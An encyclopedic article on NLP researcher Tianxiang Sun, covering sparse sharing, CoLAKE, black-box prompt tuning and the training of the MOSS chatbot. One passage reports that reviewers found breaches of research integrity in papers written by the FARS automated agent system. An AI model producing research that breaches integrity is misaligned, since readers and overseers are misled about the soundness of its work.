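# Tianxiang Sun: research career, black-box tuning and the MOSS chatbot

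## From Xidian University to Fudan and a startup

Tianxiang Sun is a Chinese researcher in natural language processing, the study of programs that read and write human language. He received his doctorate from Fudan University in Shanghai in 2024 and became known for two projects from his doctoral years. In 2022 he introduced black-box tuning, a way to adapt a language model without access to its internals. He also led the development of MOSS, one of the first public Chinese chatbots in the style of ChatGPT, which his group released in February 2023. He was joint first author of a 2024 study of whether an AI assistant can learn to admit what it does not know.

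### Basic concepts

A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible word is in a given context. Its behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers inside the network. The models Sun worked with early on had roughly a hundred million parameters, and MOSS had 16 billion. Training adjusts these numbers using a gradient, which lists how fast and in which direction the model's error would change if each parameter were increased slightly. Training software computes the gradient on a batch of text, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The calculation runs backwards through every layer, so it requires access to the whole network.

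A pre-trained language model is a network that learns to predict text on a very large corpus before developers adapt it to particular uses. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2020) explain in *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing* that human-labeled examples are expensive, and that a deep network trained on few of them will overfit, fitting those examples closely but doing badly on new ones. Raw text costs little and needs no labels because it already contains the correct answers. One common exercise hides some words of a sentence and trains the network to recover them. Another trains it to predict each word x_t from the words before it by minimizing −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), which penalizes the network heavily wherever it gave the true next word a low probability.

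Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and changes its parameters. A prompt is text added to the input to steer the model without changing its parameters. For example, a user can add "It was" after a film review and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "great" or "terrible" as the next word.

Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as people want, for instance by following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the preference model, learns from those comparisons to score the quality of any response. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. RLHF is part of post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training.

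### Into general-purpose models

Sun did his undergraduate degree at Xidian University in Xi'an and moved to Fudan in 2019 for a direct-entry doctorate, which does not require a separate master's degree. Xipeng Qiu and Xuanjing Huang supervised him in Fudan's natural language processing laboratory. Sun lists three internships during the doctorate on his home page: Amazon's Shanghai AI Lab in 2019–2020, Alibaba's research arm DAMO Academy in 2022, and Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023.

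Sun described these years in a profile that Fudan University (2024) printed in its newspaper on 7 January 2024. At Xidian he had come to see language as a key element of human intelligence. At Fudan he valued the freedom most, and compared the change to leaving a main road for open country where he could run in any direction. Students in the field usually specialized in one task, such as translation or question answering. Around 2019, Sun chose instead to work on general-purpose language models, which were not yet a mainstream subject, according to the profile.

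That last point needs some qualification, since the profile appeared a year after ChatGPT had made the choice look far-sighted. Qiu and colleagues already called fine-tuning the mainstream way to adapt pre-trained models in a survey posted in March 2020, and Qiu's publication list includes a 2019 paper on how best to fine-tune BERT, Google's widely used pre-trained model. Sun joined a laboratory that was already moving in this direction. The decision not to tie himself to one task seems to have been his own, and his first paper supports this, although it used a small conventional network and no pre-trained language model.

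### Sparse sharing

That first paper was about multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once in the hope that each will help the others. Sometimes the tasks interfere with each other instead, which is called negative transfer. Sun told the newspaper that he wanted similar tasks to share many parameters and dissimilar tasks to share few, and that he spent half a year without finding a way to do it. Then he read a machine-learning paper whose method he could adapt. It was very probably Frankle and Carbin's paper on the "lottery ticket hypothesis", because the resulting method builds directly on that work. The hypothesis is that a large network contains much smaller ones that can do equally well on their own.

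In *Learning Sparse Sharing Architectures for Multiple Tasks*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2019) start with one oversized network. For each task, they look for a mask, a string of zeros and ones that marks which parameters the task may use. To find it, they train the network on that task alone, delete the tenth of the remaining parameters with the smallest values, reset the rest to their initial values and repeat. They keep the resulting subnetwork that performs best on held-out data. Finally, they train the network on all the tasks, alternating between them. Each batch updates only the parameters that its task's mask selects, so tasks share parameters where their masks overlap.

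The team tested the method on tagging parts of speech, names, and short phrases. On a standard news dataset, a separate network scored 89.36 at recognizing names. Full sharing lowered that score to 88.68, while sparse sharing raised it to 90.35. Sparse sharing used about 396,000 parameters, compared with 534,000 for full sharing and 1.6 million for three separate networks. A harsher test paired name recognition with the artificial task of predicting a word's position in its sentence. Full sharing lowered the name recognition score by more than nine points, while sparse sharing raised it by 0.4. The advantage nearly vanished for the two tasks whose masks overlapped most, so full sharing does about as well for closely related tasks.

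Fudan University's profile credits this work with eliminating negative transfer for the first time. In the paper's introduction, sparse sharing only "helps alleviate" the problem, and earlier researchers had proposed other remedies. The experiments support a claim about three tagging tasks and one artificial pairing, not about negative transfer in general. The profile also wrongly places the work at the 2022 meeting of AAAI, a large AI conference. The paper went online in November 2019 and carries a 2020 AAAI copyright notice, which matches Sun's home page.

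### Adding facts, saving computation

Sun's next project, done during the Amazon internship, did use a pre-trained language model. Such models learn facts unreliably, and most earlier attempts to help them had given each person or place a fixed vector (a list of numbers) that a separate program had learned in advance. In *CoLAKE*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2020) wanted the relevant facts to vary with the sentence. If a text mentioning Harry Potter is about his family, for example, the useful fact is that Lily Potter is his mother, but if it is about a duel, the useful fact is that Lord Voldemort is his enemy.

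CoLAKE therefore combines the words of a sentence with part of a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact consists of two things and the relation between them. Each name in the sentence is linked to its entry in the database, along with up to 15 neighboring facts. Training hides 15 percent of all the items in the combined graph, whether words, things or relations, and the model has to fill them in from the rest. It learns language and facts together, from 26 million such graphs built from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata.

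The benefit was clearest on tasks that depended on facts. CoLAKE scored 90.5 at identifying the relation between two things named in a sentence, compared with 85.3 for RoBERTa, the model it started from, and 88.5 for the best earlier model in the comparison. The added facts did little harm on general language tasks, where CoLAKE scored 86.3 and RoBERTa 86.4. CoLAKE led the next best model by only 0.2 points at classifying what kind of thing a name refers to. On fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, it scored higher than RoBERTa but lower than plain BERT, a result Sun and colleagues attribute to RoBERTa's different vocabulary.

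Fudan University calls CoLAKE the first model to encode language and knowledge jointly at a deep level, and reports that the Chinese search company Baidu adopted its architecture in the large model ERNIE 3.0. CoLAKE was first only under a narrow definition, since the CoLAKE paper names two conceptually similar predecessors, K-BERT and BERT-MK. K-BERT added facts during fine-tuning, whereas CoLAKE learns them in pre-training, and BERT-MK dealt mainly with medicine.

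The 2020 survey, with Qiu as first author and Sun as second, dates from the same period. It classifies pre-trained models by the kind of representation they learn, their architecture, their training task, and their extensions to special settings. It also divides the field's history into two generations. The older models gave each word one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money. The newer ones compute each word's vector from the whole sentence. The journal that published the survey later gave it an award for influence.

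By 2021 researchers were publishing smaller and faster versions of these models, but they measured speed in different ways, and the main public rankings were based on accuracy alone. In *Towards Efficient NLP* (2021), a collaboration with Huawei, Liu, Sun and colleagues proposed a common test called ELUE. It covers six datasets and records a model's performance p and the number of arithmetic operations f it needs. A model's score is the average of p_i − p_EB(f_i) over its operating points, where p_EB(f) is the performance of a reference model that uses f operations. A positive score means that the model performs better on average than the reference model for the same amount of computation.

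The reference model, ElasticBERT, was the group's own. An ordinary model of this type passes a text through all its layers, commonly twelve, before answering. ElasticBERT learns during pre-training to make usable predictions at every layer, so a user can cut it down to six layers or let it stop early on easy inputs. The six-layer version averaged 89.4 on ELUE, compared with 90.5 for the full twelve-layer version, which needs twice the computation. DistilBERT, a well-known compressed model with six layers, averaged 86.9. At full depth, ElasticBERT was slightly weaker than RoBERTa. None of the outside methods with a complete set of results scored above zero, which reflects well on ElasticBERT but also means that the group was measuring other methods against its own system.

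When Sun was in the fourth year of his doctorate, a short biography on *Tianxiang Sun*, his page on the conference-talk site Underline, listed his interests as pre-trained language models and ways to make their optimization, inference and use of data more efficient. Black-box tuning came out of his interest in efficient optimization.

### Collaborators and honors

Sun did most of this work with others, often the same people. Qiu was corresponding author on all four early papers described above and heads the OpenMoss Lab, which grew out of Fudan's language-processing group. Huang co-authored the same four papers and later those on black-box tuning and MOSS. Yunfan Shao shared first authorship of the sparse sharing paper and later worked with Sun on CoLAKE, black-box tuning and MOSS. Xiangyang Liu contributed equally with Sun to ELUE and ElasticBERT, and also worked with him on MOSS and a 2022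 review of how researchers recast one type of language task as another.

Other collaborators joined Sun on later projects. Hong Qian co-wrote both black-box tuning papers. Zhengfu He worked on the second paper and on MOSS. In 2022, Zhengfu He and Sun also organized a competition on tuning pre-trained models with a prize fund of one million yuan. Qinyuan Cheng, who also worked on MOSS, shared first authorship with Sun on the study of assistants that admit ignorance. Liu and He also worked on that study.

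According to Fudan University, by January 2024 Sun had ten papers at leading conferences as first or joint first author, and more than 2,000 citations. His home page lists nine honors, four of them from 2023, the year MOSS was released, including a National Scholarship from the education ministry. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai gave him its Yunfan Award in the "Rising Star" class, which had 15 winners worldwide. He was also one of 13 students in China to receive a ByteDance Scholarship and one of ten Fudan Academic Stars from the university's science and engineering graduate schools. In 2024 he was named an Outstanding Graduate of Shanghai.

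### After the doctorate

According to his home page in January 2026, Sun was leading a language-model team at an unnamed startup. He wrote that he was interested in using post-training, especially reinforcement learning, to improve pre-trained models for various uses.

The startup is probably Analemma (Rixingji in Chinese), which Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give as their affiliation in *FARS*, a paper from June 2026. The paper lists its six human authors alphabetically by first name as equal contributors, and four of them (Sun, Shao, Liu and Qiong Tang) had worked on MOSS. According to GMT8 Press' *Fudan MOSS team core members release a brand new multi-agent system* (2026), core members of the MOSS team founded the company in March 2025, and the Shanghai Innovation Institute says it incubated the company. Analemma is separate from MOSI Intelligence, Qiu's own startup. It is unclear whether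 Sun was among Analemma's founders or what his title is there. He finished his doctorate before the company existed, so the home page could conceivably refer to an earlier employer.

FARS (Fully Automated Research System) is a set of AI agents that do AI research without human help once started. One group of agents reads the literature and proposes a hypothesis, and others plan the experiments, run them and write the paper. In its first public run, which began in February 2026 with nine suggested topics and a cluster of 160 Nvidia processors, the system finished its hundredth paper after 228.5 hours and produced 166 in all. Tang and colleagues published both weak and strong results and collected 282 reviews of 140 of the papers from volunteers, two of whom had also co-written the FARS paper. The reviewers found some strong work, but also narrow experiments, flawed methods and breaches of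 research integrity.

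## Black-box tuning: adapting a model without seeing inside it

By 2022, companies usually offered their largest language models only as a paid service. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 ran on their owners' servers, and customers sent in text and got predictions back. The owners kept the parameters private for commercial reasons and for fear of misuse, and few customers could have afforded to run the models themselves. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) called this arrangement language-model-as-a-service (LMaaS) in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, which they presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

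A customer in this position cannot fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning requires gradients. They can write a prompt by hand or put a few solved examples into the input, a method called in-context learning. Both methods depend heavily on the wording or examples chosen, and neither makes good use of labeled data. Sun wanted to know whether a customer could improve a prompt automatically, using only the model's outputs as feedback.

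### How the method works

A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. In RoBERTa-large, the 355-million-parameter model that Sun's team used, each vector has 1,024 numbers. A continuous prompt is a sequence of such vectors placed before the input text. The vectors don't have to match real words, so they can change by tiny amounts. Earlier researchers adjusted them with gradients. Black-box tuning (BBT) instead uses derivative-free optimization, trying candidates and comparing their scores.

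The user first turns the task into filling in a blank, as in the earlier example of adding "It was" to a film review. BBT then looks for

z* = arg min_z L(f(Az + p₀; X), Y)

Here X is a batch of training texts with their blanks, and Y is the list of correct words. The function f is the provider's model, which the user can query but not inspect. L is the loss, a measure of error. By default it is the cross-entropy, −log of the probability the model gives to the correct word. L could instead count wrong answers, but with so few examples a small change to the prompt often leaves the count unchanged, which gives the search no guidance.

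The starting prompt p₀ normally consists of 50 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The search changes only z, a list of d numbers between −5 and 5. The matrix A, made of random numbers fixed at the start, converts z into a change to the whole prompt.

BBT needs the matrix because the prompt is so large. Fifty tokens of 1,024 numbers each make 51,200 dimensions, far too many for ordinary derivative-free methods. BBT sets d to 500, so it searches only a thin random slice of the possible prompts. Good prompts are common enough that the slice will probably pass close to one, though it would almost certainly miss any particular prompt. This works because pre-trained models have a low intrinsic dimensionality, meaning that a search over a few numbers can find a solution nearly as good as a search over all of them. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues had found that RoBERTa could reach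 90 percent of its fully fine-tuned performance when they adjusted only a few hundred numbers, projected at random onto all its parameters. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a slice of 100 dimensions was often too small to contain a good prompt, while one of 1,000 could lead to worse results on new examples.

The search itself uses CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), an established algorithm. It maintains a normal distribution over z, which one can picture as a cloud of plausible solutions. In round t it draws each new candidate from

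z_i ~ m_t + σ_t N(0, C_t)

where m_t is the center of the cloud, σ_t its overall width and C_t a matrix that sets its shape. The provider's model scores each candidate. CMA-ES then moves the center toward the candidates with the lowest loss, stretches the cloud along directions that have brought improvement, and adjusts its width. The small search space matters here too: C has 250,000 entries for 500 dimensions, but would have 2.6 billion for the full prompt.

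By default, BBT makes 8,000 calls to the model, in 400 rounds of 20 candidates. Each call tests one candidate on all the training examples. If the provider could test all 20 candidates in one call, BBT would need only 400 calls. The user's computer needs about 30 megabytes of memory and no graphics processor. For film reviews, the search took 10.1 minutes with the model running on one consumer graphics card, about as long as fine-tuning the whole model.

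### Did it beat gradient descent?

Sun and colleagues tested BBT on seven language tasks, with 16 training examples per class and another 16 per class for choosing settings. They averaged the results over three random selections of examples. In the table, "MNLI prompt" means that BBT started from a prompt already trained on another dataset, and BBTv2 is the later version described below. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for MRPC, which uses F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

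| Task | Whole model tuned | BBT | BBT with MNLI prompt | BBTv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 85.39 | 89.56 | – | 90.33 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 91.82 | 91.50 | – | 92.86 |
| AG's News (4 topics) | 86.36 | 81.51 | – | 85.28 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 97.98 | 87.80 | – | 93.64 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 77.35 | 61.56 | 75.51 | 77.01 |
| SNLI (inference) | 54.64 | 46.58 | 83.83 | 57.27 |
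| RTE (inference) | 58.60 | 52.59 | 77.62 | 56.68 |
| Average | 78.88 | 73.01 | 83.90 | 79.01 |

According to the paper's abstract, BBT outperforms both gradient-based prompt tuning and full model tuning. The second comparison relies on the average of 83.90, for which BBT started from a pretrained prompt on the three tasks that involve pairs of sentences. The team trained that prompt by gradient descent on MNLI, a dataset of almost 400,000 sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Without that prompt, BBT averaged 73.01, almost six points below full tuning.

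The gains came mainly from SNLI and RTE, which are the same kind of task as MNLI. The prompt raised BBT's score by 37 points on SNLI and 25 on RTE. The fully tuned model had only the 16 examples per class and no training on MNLI, so the comparison was uneven. On the other five tasks, BBT beat full tuning only on SST-2. The experiment therefore does not show that a search without gradients beats tuning the whole model.

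The comparison with gradient-based prompt tuning is fairer, because both methods adjusted the same kind of prompt and could start from the same MNLI prompt. BBT scored 83.90 to gradient-based tuning's 74.42 when both started from that prompt, and 73.01 to 63.46 when neither did. Sun and colleagues suspected that gradient descent fitted the few training examples too closely, while CMA-ES explored more widely. BBT also did much better than the alternatives open to an ordinary customer, hand-written prompts and in-context learning, which averaged 62.56 and 59.36 respectively.

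### BBTv2: prompts at every layer

In his slides for *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, Sun listed two weaknesses: the method was slow on tasks with many labels, and it needed a gradient-trained prompt on difficult ones. Sun, He and colleagues addressed both in *BBTv2* (2022), a paper at EMNLP, a major language-processing conference. They acknowledged that BBT "does not completely get rid of the dependence on gradients" when it outperforms full tuning, and that many languages and models have no suitable pre-trained prompt. They also disclosed that the earlier DBPedia result had required 20,000 calls. With the usual 8,000, BBT scored 79.99 on DBPedia, and its average across tasks without the MNLI prompt fell to 71.90.

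A third problem was that with BERT and BART, two other pre-trained models, BBT could classify every SST-2 training example correctly and still barely improve on new ones. The team attributed this to the random matrix. In the first paper, they had drawn its entries from a uniform distribution, which happened to suit RoBERTa.

BBTv2 draws them from a normal distribution matched to the model in use. Each number in Az is a sum of d products. If the entries of A and z have standard deviations σ_A and σ_z and average zero, the sum has variance dσ_A²σ_z². The team wanted the changes to the prompt to be about as spread out as the model's own word vectors, whose standard deviation is σ̂. They therefore set

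σ_A = ασ̂ / (√d σ_z)

where α is an adjustable scale. This keeps the search among vectors of roughly the size that the model normally handles.

The larger change was to add a continuous prompt at every layer, not only at the input. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers, so the full prompts contain about 1.2 million numbers. BBTv2 gives each layer its own random matrix, its own list of 500 numbers and its own CMA-ES search, for a total of 12,000 numbers to search. It updates the prompts one layer at a time, from bottom to top, and then starts again. The team had first tried a single projection for all the layers, without success.

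Sun and colleagues treated the layers as independent subproblems because the network sums their outputs. Each layer adds its output to its input, so the final result of a three-layer network is f₃(x₃) + f₂(x₂) + f₁(x₁) + x₁. But x₃ depends on the outputs of the first two layers, so this division is best seen as a useful approximation.

BBTv2 averaged 79.01 across seven tasks with no gradient-trained prompt, compared with 78.88 for full tuning and 78.01 for LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters. The lead over full tuning is too small to mean much, and BBTv2 was ahead on only three of the tasks. Still, it matched full tuning without gradients, which BBT had not done. It also improved on BBT with BERT, GPT-2, BART and T5, and slightly outscored full tuning on two Chinese tasks with CPM-2, a model of about 11 billion parameters.

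The BBTv2 paper lists several limitations. The method has an extra setting to adjust, and Sun and his co-authors tested it only on classification tasks, not on writing text. They also kept to small datasets so that all the training examples would fit into one batch and the same prompt would always get the same score. With larger datasets, the score would vary from batch to batch, and CMA-ES might not cope with the noise.

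### The missing interface

In both papers, Sun's team simulated a closed service by running RoBERTa-large, a freely available model, on its own hardware. A real provider would have to accept a continuous prompt, but commercial interfaces usually take text. The team estimated that the user would upload about 6 kilobytes per call for SST-2, enough for the training texts and the 500 numbers in z but not the full prompt. The provider would therefore also have to store the matrix A and use it to turn those numbers into a prompt.

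BBTv2 requires even more access, since the provider must insert vectors at all 24 layers. Someone must also measure the spread of the model's internal values to set σ_A. Sun and colleagues anticipated the objection that this "breaks the black-box" and replied that internal values can count as model outputs, as they do in feature-extraction methods. That is reasonable if the provider is willing to supply them, but it assumes a more open service than one that exchanges only text.

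Commercial services also limit what they return. According to *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025), they typically give probabilities for only the five most likely next tokens. For classification, this is a smaller obstacle than supplying the vectors to the model, because a well-written prompt nearly always puts words such as "yes" and "no" among those five.

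One way around it is to search for a better text prompt. InstructZero, a 2023 method by Lichang Chen and colleagues, optimizes a continuous prompt for an open model, which then writes a text instruction for the closed one. Alternatively, providers could offer a suitable interface. Zheng, Tan and colleagues noted in *Black-box Prompt Tuning with Subspace Learning* (2023) that Amazon's Bedrock service had one for learning prompts. They suggested that providers could also prepare good search spaces for many customers to share.

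### Later work

Zheng and colleagues made that suggestion because they thought the random choice of search space made BBT and BBTv2 work unevenly across tasks and models. Their method learns the space from a group of similar tasks. It adjusts a prompt for each task by gradient descent, then changes the matrix and starting prompt so that one small space contains good prompts for all the tasks. The customer then searches that space without gradients. Zheng and colleagues reported better results than earlier black-box methods on classification, judging translations and generating text.

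Two years later, *CBP-Tuning* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested the original BBT on LLaMA-2-7B, a newer model about 20 times the size of RoBERTa-large. BBT raised accuracy by about nine points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but lowered average accuracy across four sets of commonsense questions by 5.98 points. Its success with small classifiers did not carry over reliably to a larger model that generates its answers.

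Their remedy also reintroduces gradients on the provider's side. The provider trains a small network that produces prompts for a field such as medicine. The customer then uses CMA-ES to adjust the network's input, a list of 500 numbers, without sending the provider any private training data. On medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B scored 1.53 percent with no adaptation, 24.50 after the provider's training and 28.90 after the customer's search, so most of the improvement came from the provider's training. On the commonsense questions, the customer's search took only 300 calls.

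Other researchers leave the closed model's prompt alone and correct its output. In proxy tuning, the user fine-tunes a small open model and measures how this changes its scores for each possible next word. The user then adds the same change to the large model's scores:

s = s_large + (s_small, tuned − s_small, untuned)

Xie and colleagues describe methods of this kind as the dominant alternative to BBT. A more accurate variant queries the large model on every training example, which is expensive. Their own version queries it on about 1 percent of the examples and uses a statistical model to estimate the large model's outputs for the rest.

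Across 11 tasks, this raised the average accuracy of Llama2-13B from 55.92 to 86.85 percent, with 1.38 percent of the calls that the other variant needed. Much of the gain came from the small model, however. Llama2-7B, which served as the proxy, reached 85.33 percent when fine-tuned and used alone. The team also tried a truly closed model, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, on RTE. Accuracy rose from 90.91 to 93.45 percent after 31 training calls, but that is a difference of seven answers on 275 test questions. Proxy tuning fits existing interfaces better than BBT does, but the user needs the hardware to train and run a second model.

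BBT's original design has found a more natural use in privacy research. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) considers a hospital or bank that wants to adapt a company's model, where neither side will reveal its data or parameters. In secure multi-party computation, each side splits its numbers into random-looking shares, and two servers calculate with the shares without seeing the originals. Computing gradients this way takes a lot of time and communication. One round of fine-tuning RoBERTa-large took about ten minutes and 970 gigabytes of communication. BBT needs only the model's forward calculation, and the data owner can run CMA-ES privately. The missing interface doesn't matter here because the two sides design the system together.

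The reported speedup is about twelvefold over full fine-tuning, but only part of it comes from Sun's method. Avoiding gradients cut the time per round from 652 to 174 seconds. A more efficient form of attention, the operation that relates words to one another, then cut it to 55 seconds. The accuracy tests again used RoBERTa-large and small classification datasets, so they do not show that the approach would work on a current large model.

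*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used an evolution strategy, the kind of algorithm CMA-ES is, to adjust all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion parameters. (The first author is Xin Qiu, not Sun's supervisor.) In each round, the algorithm makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores each copy's answers, and moves the parameters toward the alterations that scored best. On a puzzle that involves building a target number from given numbers, it raised Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the best reinforcement-learning result.

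Sun had assumed that such a search needed a much smaller space, but this result suggests that it does not always need one. The newer algorithm doesn't learn a covariance matrix, so it can handle billions of dimensions. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) built each random change from two thin matrices instead of one large one. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with many candidates, and they tested populations of more than a million. On reasoning tasks, their method was competitive with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

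Both methods change the model's parameters, so customers of a closed service cannot use them. Like Sun's black-box tuning, they do without gradients, but they don't serve his aim of making closed models adaptable. Neither is based mainly on his work. Qiu, Gan and colleagues cite both of his papers as examples of prompt optimization, but base their algorithm on older research, including a 2017 study from OpenAI.

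Sun valued this line of work above MOSS, the chatbot that made him widely known. In January 2024, he told Fudan University's newspaper that he considered black-box tuning his most valuable research because it posed a problem and did not merely offer a solution. Later research largely supports that view. Zhao and colleagues and Xie and colleagues were still working on how to adapt a model whose owner won't give access to its internals, although Zhao's group had added gradient training to Sun's solution and Xie's group had replaced it.

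## MOSS: building and releasing a chatbot at a university

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That December, Sun and most of the other doctoral students in his laboratory were rushing to finish papers for ACL, the leading conference in their field. Sun put his paper aside and started building a chatbot. According to Fudan University's profile of him, he worked alone at first and only wanted to find out what kind of training could produce something like ChatGPT with limited resources.

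Qiu described a longer history in Fudan University's *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023), a newspaper report on the launch. His group had been releasing Chinese text-generating models since 2021 and had begun training large language models in 2022. It had then spent half a year working out how to make them follow instructions and hold a conversation. That work must have begun before ChatGPT's release, because MOSS launched less than three months after it. Both accounts can be true if Sun started the chatbot alone but drew on the group's earlier work.

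### From first test to open release

The team's most exciting day came just before the Spring Festival, on 19 January 2023 according to Pandaily's *Fudan University Team Introduces ChatGPT-like Model MOSS*. Sun typed in a question in Chinese, and the model answered it correctly in English. Chinese made up less than 0.1 percent of its training data, and nobody had taught it to translate. Qiu said he was too excited to sleep that night. In a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens, 0.1 percent can still be hundreds of millions of tokens, which makes the result less surprising. The result encouraged the team to think that a model could learn most of its knowledge from English text and use it in Chinese.

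The group opened MOSS to the public on 20 February, naming it after the quantum computer in the Chinese science-fiction film *The Wandering Earth 2*. The announcement drew tens of millions of hits on the social network Weibo, and the site crashed within hours, according to Arab News' *China Fudan University team apologises after ChatGPT-style platform crashes hours after launch* (2023), a Reuters story. The next day the team apologized, called MOSS "a very immature model", and said that an academic laboratory had neither the computers nor the engineering experience for so much traffic. TechNode's *Fudan University's ChatGPT-like platform MOSS crashes due to high demand* (2023) reported that access was by invitation from then on.

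MOSS was China's first ChatGPT-style chatbot only under a narrow definition. Another such service, ChatYuan, had opened on 3 February and lasted six days, according to Global Voices (2023), which calls it China's first. State media called MOSS the first Chinese rival to ChatGPT, and Qian (2023), in *Fudan University Releases China's First ChatGPT-Like Bot for Public Testing*, made a similar claim. The university's profile of Sun calls MOSS the first conversational large language model released to the public in China, while the team's own paper describes it as one of the pioneers. MOSS came out before Baidu's ERNIE Bot, which followed on 16 March.

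"We discovered a lot of problems during the beta test," Sun said in SHINE's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023). He said the answers were a mixture of good and bad, and the Chinese ones were especially uneven. For the next version, he hoped "to raise the lower limit" by improving the worst answers. The project's launch page, MOSS (2023), also warned of false statements, ignored instructions and occasional harmful responses.

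Qiu had hoped to publish the model by the end of March. In April he told a forum at Fudan that Chinese developers had limited resources and rarely shared data, so they kept repeating each other's work. According to Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like bot MOSS to be open source in mid-April* (2023), he thought an open model would let them concentrate on particular fields, such as education or e-commerce. On 21 April the group released code, data and models, including a version that could use a search engine and other tools.

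Anyone could now download MOSS. A compressed version ran on a single high-end gaming card, and companies could use the model commercially without charge if they signed a form. But the release left out the preference model and the final version of MOSS, which OpenMOSS's model card still lists as coming "in the near future". The main chatbot in the release had therefore not gone through the last stage of training.

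### Who did what

Sun's home page describes MOSS as a "project led by Tianxiang Sun". The university's newspaper called him the main developer in March 2023, while SHINE called Qiu the head of the developers and Sun "a leading developer". These descriptions are compatible, since Qiu ran the group and spoke for the project in the press. Sun led the chatbot's development and, according to the profile, started it.

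At the time of the launch, the newspaper reported that the MOSS team consisted of eight students under Qiu, and Qiu said that more than 30 students in the laboratory worked on the foundations of large language models. Shanghai AI Laboratory supplied the processors. The project's paper, *MOSS* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has 24 authors, with Sun first and Qiu last as corresponding author. Most of the other 22 were students, including Ke Chen, an undergraduate who worked on the software behind the service. The paper does not break down their contributions, so there is no way to credit Sun personally with a particular part of the method.

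### Training on another model's conversations

The team wanted a model with more than 10 billion parameters, because research at the time suggested that abilities such as following instructions appeared only in large models. It also had to be small enough to fine-tune on one machine with eight processors. The group's earlier Chinese-only models had proved a poor basis for a general assistant, so the team started from CodeGen, an open 16-billion-parameter model that the American company Salesforce had built for writing programs, and added Chinese tokens to its vocabulary.

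Sun and colleagues report a pre-training corpus of 677 billion tokens, of which 57 percent were English, 28 percent computer code and 15 percent Chinese. According to the model card, the team took CodeGen and trained it further on 100 billion Chinese and 20 billion English tokens, so the 677 billion evidently include the text CodeGen had already been trained on. In the paper, they report that pre-training took two months on 128 Nvidia A100 processors.

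A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI had paid people to write example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the university could not afford to do the same. Sun's team instead used OpenAI's models to generate the answers, in two rounds.

For the first round, the team wrote 188 prompts by hand. It gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a few at a time as examples and had it generate similar ones, eventually collecting over a million. Text-davinci-003 had been trained to avoid harm and tended not to generate aggressive requests, so the team took nearly 39,000 of those from a public collection by the AI company Anthropic. Text-davinci-003 then wrote both sides of conversations of up to ten turns. The model's instructions described MOSS as polite and thorough, gave MOSS's name, maker and birthday, and listed things MOSS could not do, such as see or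 feel.

Fine-tuning on these conversations produced the chatbot that the public tried in February. Its users gave the team a record of what people actually ask, which it had lacked. After removing duplicates and very short entries, the team had about 100,000 prompts. Just over half were open questions, and 13.5 percent were about code. The team chose about 10,000 of them as new examples, generated similar prompts, and had gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, turn them into about 1.1 million new conversations. The team then fine-tuned MOSS again on these to produce what the paper calls MOSS-SFT.

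The launch page said that MOSS would be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and defined honesty as giving truthful answers. The training data covered a narrower kind of honesty, which the paper describes mainly as the assistant having the right information about itself, such as its name and developer. The first round had about 255,000 prompts of this kind. The second had 4,973 examples, roughly half a percent of the data (rounded to 1 percent in the paper). Sun later took up the different problem of teaching an assistant to recognize the limits of its knowledge.

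### Preference-aware training

SFT teaches a model to imitate every example equally, whether good or mediocre. To teach MOSS the difference, the team first needed a preference model, so the researchers prepared 113,000 more conversations and collected six final responses to each, one from MOSS-SFT and five from OpenAI models ranging from the small and weak text-ada-001 to gpt-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 then picked the better response in each of the 15 possible pairs.

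The preference model gives a response y to a conversation x a score r(x, y). Training minimizes

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where y_w is the response GPT-4 preferred, y_l is the other one, E is the average over all pairs, and σ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If both responses get the same score, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response is ahead by 3 points, σ is about 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

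The usual next step is RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes responses, and PPO adjusts its parameters to increase

E[r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))]

Here π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response y, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives it. The second term penalizes the model for moving too far from the original, and β sets the size of the penalty. Sun and colleagues objected that PPO is sensitive to its settings and takes a lot of compute because it needs several additional models during training. They could also have had MOSS write several responses to every question and shown the user the highest-scoring one, but that would have made each answer slower.

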